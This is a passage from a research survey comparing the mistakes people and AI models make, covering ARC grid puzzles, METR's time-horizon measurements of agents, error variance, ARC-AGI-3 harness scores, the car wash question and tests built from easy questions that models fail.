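For each puzzle, the researchers had a short program that carries out the correct rule. They showed a language model this program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program would produce that answer. They then ran each edited program and discarded any that failed to reproduce the answer, allowing for one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. Different programs can often produce the same wrong grid, so a matching program shows a rule the solver could have followed, which may not be the one they used.

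The programs that reproduced people's errors were shorter than the correct ones, by 19 percent on the puzzles where a person had written the correct program. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can shorten a program but not lengthen it. When LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers as a check, those programs were 5 percent shorter. The remaining 14 percentage points suggest that people settled on simpler rules.

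In one puzzle, for example, the solver has to find which of eight rotations and reflections of a shape fits the coloured cells around it. Some people always used the same reflection. A program that does this doesn't need fourteen of the lines in the correct program.

Of the errors the search could reproduce, 45 percent came from basing a decision on the wrong feature, such as an object's position when its rarity mattered. This was the most common type of error overall and for each model configuration.

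The next table compares people and models on the puzzles that have human-written programs. "Extra simplicity" is how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than those for correct answers, in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Extra simplicity | Rule fits some but not all examples | No recognizable link to the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 | 22.1% | 22.3% |
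| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 9.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The two more accurate configurations proposed wrong rules that fitted part of the evidence more often than people's did, and were less than half as likely to have no recognizable link to the correct rule. Some of this difference may come from the puzzles, since a strong model fails on fewer of them and those may lead to different errors. But the differences between configurations were similar on the 56 puzzles where people and every configuration made errors that the search could reproduce.

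LeGris and colleagues used classifiers to tell model errors from human ones, based on the changes to each program. The classifiers could not do this reliably for the more accurate configurations. Their score is the probability that they rank a model's error as more machine-like than a human error on the same puzzle, so 0.5 is chance. It was between 0.57 and 0.63 for the two configurations that were more accurate than people, and between 0.68 and 0.77 for the two weaker ones.

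LeGris and colleagues warn that accuracy alone may not explain why the more accurate models' mistakes seem more like people's. Reasoning effort also differed between configurations, and the classifiers had far fewer errors to learn from for the stronger ones (197 and 236, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker ones). The classifiers also used only how often each operation appeared, so a better classifier might find differences that they missed.

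The comparison also leaves out many failures, including some of the least human ones. GPT-OSS at high effort gave 1,153 wrong responses, but 411 contained no usable grid, in some cases because the model ran out of space before finishing. After further filtering, the search reproduced 355, so the resemblance to people is based on 31 percent of this configuration's failures. The search reproduced 37 percent of failures for Qwen3.5-27B and 43 percent for people on the same set of puzzles.

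### The same kind of mistake on different puzzles

Puzzle difficulty correlated much more strongly between models than between models and people. This is partly because some comparisons were between GPT-OSS and itself at different levels of effort. But even the least similar pair of configurations had a correlation of 0.49, while the highest correlation between any configuration and people was 0.34.

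Someone reviewing a model's answers to such puzzles would therefore have a fairly good idea of what kind of error to look for, but not which puzzles to look for it in. Checking the proposed rule against every example in a puzzle would catch any rule that fits only some of them. But checking only the puzzles that people find hard would miss many of the errors.

People and models can also find the same things hard for different reasons. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied words whose meaning depends on who is speaking. In their test, a boy and a girl stand on opposite sides of a table with objects on it. The participant takes the role of one of them and picks the right sentence from four, such as "I prefer mine" or "You prefer that one".

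The 360 adults were best at naming objects, worse at choosing between "mine" and "yours", and worst at choosing between "this one" and "that one". Five of the seven models had the same order, but with a wider gap:

| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" or "yours" | 93% | 85.7% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| "This one" or "that one" | 83% | 70.2% (GPT-4o) |

The best models made roughly twice as many errors as people. Dong and colleagues attribute the models' difficulties to trouble with spatial reasoning and with taking another person's perspective. They suggest people find "this" and "that" harder than "mine" and "yours" because distance is a matter of degree and ownership is not. Step-by-step instructions brought the models close to human performance on "mine" and "yours". On "this" and "that", the instructions mainly helped models work out whose view to take, not which word to use.

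With only three tasks, a model would match people's order by chance one time in six. The gap sizes are also approximate, because people saw where the characters were looking, while the models got a marker on the object and a written description.

### Human text or limited effort

If models do make human-like mistakes, they may have picked them up from the human writing they were trained on. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compares people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mentions human annotations of training data as another possible source of bias.

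*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the bat-and-ball study, suggests why a model might accept a question's false assumption. Writers rarely respond to a question by objecting to it, so training text contains few examples of that. When asked where a whale's gills are, the model follows the usual pattern and gives a location, even though whales have no gills.

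But the researchers consider human text only a partial explanation, because GPT-3 also gave the tempting wrong answers to puzzles it had never seen. Its answers seem to have depended on particular phrases. When the researchers removed the words "more than" from the puzzles about prices, which also made the puzzles easier, GPT-3 got all of them right. GPT-3-davinci-003 also gave the tempting wrong answers more often than people did, so it was not simply reproducing people's habits. ChatGPT-4 was trained on human writing too, yet it avoided these mistakes.

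The other explanation is that any solver with limited time or computation has to stop searching at some point. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for settling for the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A person who finds a rule that works for two examples out of three may stop looking, and so may a model. LeGris and colleagues favour this explanation. They point out that people's partial rules fitted the first examples on the screen more often than the last ones, as if people had checked in order and stopped early. They also note that puzzle designers may put the simpler examples first, which would produce the same pattern.

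The best evidence for satisficing comes from GPT-OSS. The model has the same training at all three levels of effort, so its training data can't explain why its errors changed. With less effort, its wrong rules became simpler, as the satisficing explanation predicts.

But the mistakes also became less like people's. At low effort, the wrong rules fitted fewer of the examples and were easiest for the classifiers to tell from people's. ChatGPT-4's errors, by contrast, became more human when it couldn't write out its reasoning. The tasks may explain the difference. The human mistake in the bat-and-ball puzzle takes one easy subtraction, so a hurried solver makes it right away. In a grid puzzle, even finding a rule that fits two examples out of three takes some work, and a solver making very little effort may not get that far. If so, a model's mistakes would be most like people's when it does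 about as much work as they do.

The two explanations are compatible. Limited effort can explain why a solver stops too early, while training can influence which rules it tries first. If people and models try different rules first, that would also help explain why they make similar mistakes on different puzzles, because a solver who tries the right rule first will succeed even if it stops early. LeGris and colleagues found some signs of this. Programs for the models' errors more often included an extra piece of arithmetic (10 to 16 percent, compared with about 5 percent for people's errors). People more often left out a single step of drawing or recolouring (about 12 percent, compared with 2 to 9 percent for models).

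## On long tasks, does the time a person needs predict where AI agents fail?

AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and work through many steps on their own, generally fail more often on software tasks that take a skilled person longer. But human time predicts failure much less well among tasks of similar length, and agents still fail on some tasks that take a person only a few minutes.

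### How METR times people and fits a curve

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests how much AI systems can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes them about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

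The method has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there is no usable time.
2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times.
3. For each agent, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to its success rates:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50 percent success rate, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon is measured in human time, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

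Only successful human attempts count towards a task's length. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because people often lacked the right expertise or gave up early under a payment scheme that encouraged them to move on. That makes sense for measuring length, but a time horizon therefore shows only whether agents fail on tasks that take people a long time, not whether they fail on the tasks that people fail on.

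### A good guide over a wide range

The time people needed for a task accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the models' average success (R² of about 0.8). But the tasks took people from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 100,000 to one, and even a rough measure of difficulty can account for much of the variation over a range that wide.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, estimates how far a task's difficulty for models departs from what its length suggests. One standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the human time by 4.7. A one-hour task would therefore be about as hard for models as a typical 13-minute task if it were one standard deviation easier than average, and about as hard as a typical task of nearly five hours if it were one standard deviation harder. Some of this spread comes from errors in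 the human times, but these would explain less than half of it, going by the size of the errors in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

GPT-5's results varied widely among tasks of similar length. Its 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same 50 percent chance of success, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had all successes or all failures, even with only six attempts at each. So most of these results depended on something about the task other than its length.

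Part of the explanation is how "messy" a task is. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or the possibility of an irreversible mistake. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when it had reason to limit how often it tested the function.

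Such weaknesses may not last. On one public task of that kind, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 83 percent of attempts, according to METR. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the features partly because they expected the models of the time to struggle with them.

The kind of work matters even more. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within programming, the time a person needs can fail to predict whether a model succeeds. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which should roughly track the hours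 of work. The METR researcher who reports this doesn't know why.

### Whose time counts

The same task can take one skilled person much longer than another. Kwa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on real issues from one of METR's code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these issues as the staff who maintained the code.

One issue required simple comments in ten files. It took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed in about 30 attempts. That failure is surprising given the maintainers' time, but not given the contractor's. However, contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the surrounding code.

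The choice of person also affects SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software fixes. Its annotators sorted the tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, according to how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues used these bands to calculate horizons, the weaker models looked much worse than they did on METR's tasks:

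| | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

A horizon of 50 seconds suggests that Claude 3 Opus failed on most fixes that would take an engineer only a minute or two. But METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the under-15-minute band. This small sample suggests that many failures on "easy" fixes were on work that would take an outsider much longer. Other failures may have come from the benchmark's faulty tests.

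### Where the measurement runs out

The best agents can now do most of METR's tasks, so few tasks remain that show where agents fail. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

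In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered the 50 percent figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because they included a few research tasks on which the model did unusually well.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, gives the model's 50 percent horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The result shows that the model is very capable but gives little evidence about which multi-day tasks it would fail on.

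The 80 percent horizon also depends on how researchers treat unusually hard tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gives 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. Someone handing over a task doesn't know whether it is unusually hard, so the definition based on random tasks is more useful. A statistician who works with METR agreed with that definition but, using a different statistical model, found 80 percent horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's.

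### Short tasks are safer, but not safe

For example, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon on the original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model's 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes.

At 80 percent success, (t/h)^b must equal 0.25. With t = 27 minutes and h = 289 minutes, b is about 0.58. The formula then gives a failure rate of about 3.5 percent on one-minute tasks and 8.5 percent on five-minute tasks.

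These rates are extrapolated from a fitted curve, not counted from failures on tasks of those lengths. METR later found that a fitting error had made the curves slightly too shallow, which would overstate the risk of failure on short tasks.

If short tasks are common enough, they can account for most of an agent's failures, even though each one is far less likely to fail than a long task. Suppose this agent gets 100 five-minute tasks and 5 four-hour tasks. The curve predicts eight or nine failures on the short tasks and two or three on the long ones. As with the invented model B, most of the failures are on tasks that looked safe.

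METR also reports that models occasionally fail short tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures flatten the fitted curve. To measure the effect, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without the failures on short tasks.

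How often agents fail on such tasks is much less certain. METR tried several other curves, and the one that best predicted results not used to fit it had the same steepness for every model. For Opus 4.6, that curve gives a b of about 0.84 instead of 0.6. This change of curve alone lowers the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

This uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether human time is becoming a worse guide as models improve. In the original study, models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they are about ten times shorter, so success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. That could mean a larger share of the remaining failures is on short tasks, but it could also come from errors in the human times or from having so few long tasks.

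Directly measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time would require far more tasks. METR estimates that it would take about 300 varied tasks in each length band, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If 2 percent were faulty, even a perfect agent would appear to fail 2 percent of the time.

### A hundred easy steps

An agent can fail at a long task even when no single step is hard. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.5 percent of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.995^100, or about 61 percent. With 200 such steps, the probability is 37 percent.

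Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model of this kind for METR's data. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then falls exponentially with length:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50 percent horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, this half-life model fits well, which suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

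If so, human time predicts failure because longer tasks have more opportunities for a mistake. Long tasks would be hard for people only in the way that adding two forty-digit numbers is, because of the number of steps, and checking the most difficult step wouldn't reliably find the error.

A constant failure rate would also make short tasks much safer than METR's curve suggests. This table applies both formulas to Claude Opus 4.5, using the same 50 percent horizon:

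| Human time for the task | Failure rate on METR's curve | Failure rate if the risk per minute is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| 27 minutes | 20% | 6% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 60% | 76% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since concluded that an agent's chance of failing at any given moment probably falls as a task continues, rather than staying constant. Agents therefore do worse than his first model implied on short tasks, and better on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon.

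A falling rate has at least two possible explanations. Agents may make many of their fatal mistakes early, for example by misreading the instructions, so an agent that starts well will probably finish. Or the risk may be constant within each task but much higher for some tasks than for others, which also makes the risk seem to fall when the tasks are averaged together. GPT-5's results somewhat favour the second explanation, because they show that tasks of similar length carry very different risks.

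### Which steps go wrong

To find out where agents fail, someone has to read the records of their failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues did this for 63 runs and gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up early, or submitting without checking | 8 | 16 |
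| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Only 7 of o1's 32 failures came mainly from wrong reasoning at a crucial step. In half of the 32, the agent stopped too soon, often before it had looked at all the code or information it needed. Many of these failures could have happened at steps that a careful person would find easy, but the researchers didn't rate how hard each step was for people. Both o1 and GPT-4 are also old models, and o1's failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's because o1 had solved more of the easy ones.

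Some mistakes were clearly avoidable and had little to do with how hard the programming was. When a task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o searched only among buildings completed that year. In another task, the instructions told agents that a local file explained how to use a piece of software, but the agents typically guessed the commands first and read the file only after getting an error.

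### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Some failures may be random slips. A slip can happen on an easy step, but it won't happen on the same step every time, so it reflects neither a difficulty shared with people nor a consistent weakness of the model. To calculate what fraction of a model's error is random, Hägele and colleagues run it on the same question many times and split the error in two:

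error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance.

In their software experiments, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed on each attempt. If the model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance is a fraction p of the error. At a 90 percent pass rate, 90 percent of the error is variance, so a rare failure at something the model can usually do counts as mostly random.

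Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still more random in the longer attempts, although these were right about as often as the shorter ones. Long reasoning may not be the cause, because a model whose reasoning has gone off track may also write more.

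Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the remaining errors tended to become more random as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. On easy questions, they became more consistent, as would happen if the larger models still missed a few questions nearly every time. "Easy" means that the largest model needed only short reasoning, so people might not find the same questions easy.

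Consistent errors on easy questions could mean that models fail systematically in ways people would not expect, or they could come from faulty answer keys like those Vendrow and colleagues found. Hägele and colleagues assume the keys contain no errors, so someone would have to check individual questions to tell the two apart.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. In METR's results, if GPT-5 had an average success rate of 50 percent on the tasks it sometimes solved, about a third of its failures were on those tasks, where another attempt might have succeeded. The other two thirds were on tasks it failed every time. An agent may not get a second attempt, because it can't take back an email or restore a permanently deleted file.

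## Which problems that people find easy do strong models still fail?

Most of the tests discussed so far mix easy and hard items, but some researchers look for unexpected failures directly by building tests that people do well on and models fail. The strongest models of 2026 have caught up with people on several of these tests. They still occasionally get simple questions wrong, most often ones that depend on seeing an image accurately.

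### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now maintains. ARC Prize (2025) described the second version's design as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".

The first two versions are the grid puzzles described earlier. The second version's rules involve more steps, and some depend on what a symbol stands for. The third version is a set of small games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the solver has to find out by trying things, then combine what it has learned on later levels.

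| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Human result | At least one of about ten people solved 98.8% of puzzles | At least two people solved every puzzle | At least two of ten people solved every game |
| Early machine score | About 20% (2020) | 3.0% (May 2025) | 0.50% (at release) |
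| Later machine score | 97.5% (July 2026) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The human times and the scores for 2020 and March 2026 come from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 98.8 percent comes from *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people recruited online. The 3.0 percent is the score *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports for OpenAI's o3. The July scores are for Claude Opus 5, as reported by The Decoder, and the 62.7 percent is GPT-6 Astra's score.

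ARC Prize often summarizes the human results as "100%". For ARC-AGI-2, this means that the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, not that a typical person solves all of them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, says that about 75 percent of participants solve a given ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the designers' own paper implies a human score of about 53 percent.

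The rule for ARC-AGI-3 is similarly lenient. If only one person in five could solve a game, at least two out of ten would still solve it about 62 percent of the time, and the game could then go into the test. Many of the games were easier, with six or more people solving them. But by the definition used here, a game that most people fail is humanly hard, so a model's failure on it isn't alien.

### What a score of 0.50 percent meant

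ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how few actions it needs, as well as on whether it finishes. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, then

level score = (h/a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent for that level. The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level (or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did). ARC Prize originally used the second-best person, but it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this made the baseline depend too much on lucky early choices. Later levels count for more, and a model can't earn much more than full marks on any level.

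In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release, scored 0.50 percent. It must have failed to finish most levels, because slowness alone would not lower a score that far. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, and a model that finished every level at that pace would have scored about 4 percent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models identified what individual actions did but didn't combine these observations into an understanding of the game. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had found that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two findings and scored zero.

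### Why 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent are both correct

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the test with one *harness* and 99.9 percent with another. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

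Every company's models can run under the Standard harness, so Astra's 62.7 percent under that harness is the score to compare with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from a different harness, with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the Standard harness.

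With its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Its main difficulty on the Standard harness therefore seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out. OpenAI had found something similar in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness.

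Some earlier failures had a different cause. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an experiment in which a harness from Duke University let Opus 4.6 search its own history with code. The model's score rose from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at zero on another.

People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so a failure caused by lost reasoning is clearly unlike a human one. An engineer can also fix it without changing the model. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, less than six months after the best model had scored 0.50 percent.

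### Walking to the car wash

ARC games are unusual tasks, but models also fail in unexpected ways on everyday questions. In early 2026, many people asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get their car cleaned. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times, and the model recommended walking every time. Adding information about the car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate from zero to 30 percent. Telling the model to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85 percent, even though this added no information about the car.

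*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined why models give the wrong answer by measuring how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" when they had to choose at once. Six preferred "walk" in every wording of the question. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards "drive", while changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and inconsistent effects. The preference for walking also changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. So the models mostly answered as if the question were whether 100 metres is a short walk.

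The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" every time. Across this and two similar scenarios, it got 16 out of 18 prompts right, while the other six models together got 9 out of 108. But these models had no chance to reason first, so the result probably overstates how often they would fail in ordinary use. As with the bat-and-ball puzzles, the answer given without reasoning is the obvious wrong one.

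A newer model didn't solve the problem reliably. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Jo's instructions about setting out the task to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 attempts. With the same instructions inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

In July, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) still gave examples of this error from Gemini and DeepSeek. One reply called the question trickier than it sounds and then recommended walking unless the user had trouble getting around. These examples show that the error persisted, but not how often it occurred. The success rates for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are weak evidence about the larger models released since then.

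### Trick questions and children's puzzles

SimpleBench covers a wider range of everyday reasoning, with 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal traps. In one published example, someone puts ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the question is how many whole cubes are left at the end. The realistic answer is zero because the cubes have melted, but a model that treats the question as arithmetic will calculate how many went in.

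People no longer have a clear lead on this test. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports scores of 83.7 percent for people and 81.9 percent for the top model, Claude Fable. Tabbit, which relays the test's leaderboard, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored 86.6 percent. According to Epoch AI, the human score comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions. They got about one question in six wrong, so people find some of the questions tricky too.

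Models had much more trouble with images. *BabyVision* (2026) tests visual skills that children develop before or alongside language, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults got 94.1 percent of its 388 items right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 49.7 percent, a lower score than six-year-olds got.

That result is from January 2026, and models have improved since. But vision was still the main weakness in a broader test that Google DeepMind published in November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts in groups of four related ones. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

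The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right four times out of four within a group. Kelly and colleagues call this a reliability gap, but much of it follows from the single-attempt scores. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time will be right four times in a row about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴).

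In every group, all five models were right at least once in four attempts. If they had always failed on the same 3 percent of groups, they would have been right four times out of four on the other 97 percent. Their errors on easy questions were therefore mostly intermittent, so a model that answers an easy question correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from the 18 models in the study. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

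### Why models fail on easy questions

Researchers have proposed several causes. More than one can contribute to the same error.

For a time, leading chatbots often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. A language model receives text as tokens instead of letters, so the word may reach it as two or three pieces, each represented by a number. To count the r's, the model has to have learned how each piece is spelled, while a person can see the letters. Newer models rarely make this mistake, partly because a model can write the word out one letter at a time.

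**Some strong models do better on common tasks and probable answers.** Besides the cipher result described earlier, *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, reports a similar effect in arithmetic. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at an equally simple formula that people rarely use. McCoy and colleagues later found that o1, which reasons before it answers, did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text.

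**Matching to a familiar puzzle.** In a traditional riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. In 2024, people found that some models still described several trips when asked how a man and a goat could cross in a boat that held both. The question looked enough like the riddle to trigger its solution. A person who knows the riddle might make the same mistake, but would probably notice it on rereading the question.

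**Loss of visual detail.** *BabyVision* argues that vision-language models rely on what they know from language to make up for weak vision. This could explain an error on the mugs. "A table with steaming mugs" describes the picture well, but someone with only that description couldn't tell which mugs had no steam. Further reasoning can't recover a detail the model never took in, which fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped less with images.

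The car wash question points to another cause, which *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* calls salience bias. The question mentions the distance but not the need for the car, so the distance has more influence on the answer. People have a similar weakness, as the bat-and-ball puzzle shows, but a person who imagines the trip to the car wash will notice that the car is missing.

These causes suggest different remedies. A model with time to reason can spell out a word or state the purpose of a trip, but poor vision may require changes to the part of the model that processes images.

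### What a test made of failures can't show

None of these tests shows how common failures people would not expect are, because their designers chose questions or tasks that models were likely to get wrong. Kelly and colleagues, for example, list "Shock Value" among their criteria for choosing prompts, meaning that a failure by a leading model would be surprising.

A score of zero on a test built from a model's known failures shows that those failures exist, but it gives almost no information about how often a user will meet one. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of a million easy questions. A researcher can put 200 of those 10,000 failures into a test and report that the model scored zero. If the model failed on only 0.1 percent, the researcher could still make an equally difficult test from the 1,000 failures, and the score would again be zero, although the model would be ten times as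 reliable.

Selection can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a second model also fails on 1 percent of the million questions, but its failures are unrelated to the first model's. It would fail on only about 2 of the 200 questions and score 99 percent, so it would appear to have solved the problem even though it fails just as often on the full million. Real models share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller. Still, a rising score on a fixed set of past failures is weak evidence that alien failures in general have become rarer.

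A better estimate would come from easy questions that researchers choose before they know which ones models fail. Some evidence from earlier sections is closer to this. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on about 5 percent of its attempts at the Dutch puzzles that all three people solved, and METR's agents occasionally failed on tasks of a few minutes. *Humanity's First Exam* looked for prompts on which a failure would be striking, so the best models' error rate of 2 to 4 percent is harder to interpret, and their rate on everyday easy questions is probably lower.

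### Whether failures disappear or move

When models solve a test, its designers usually find another that the models can't. In May 2025, o3 scored 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent on ARC-AGI-1, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports, but 0.50 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

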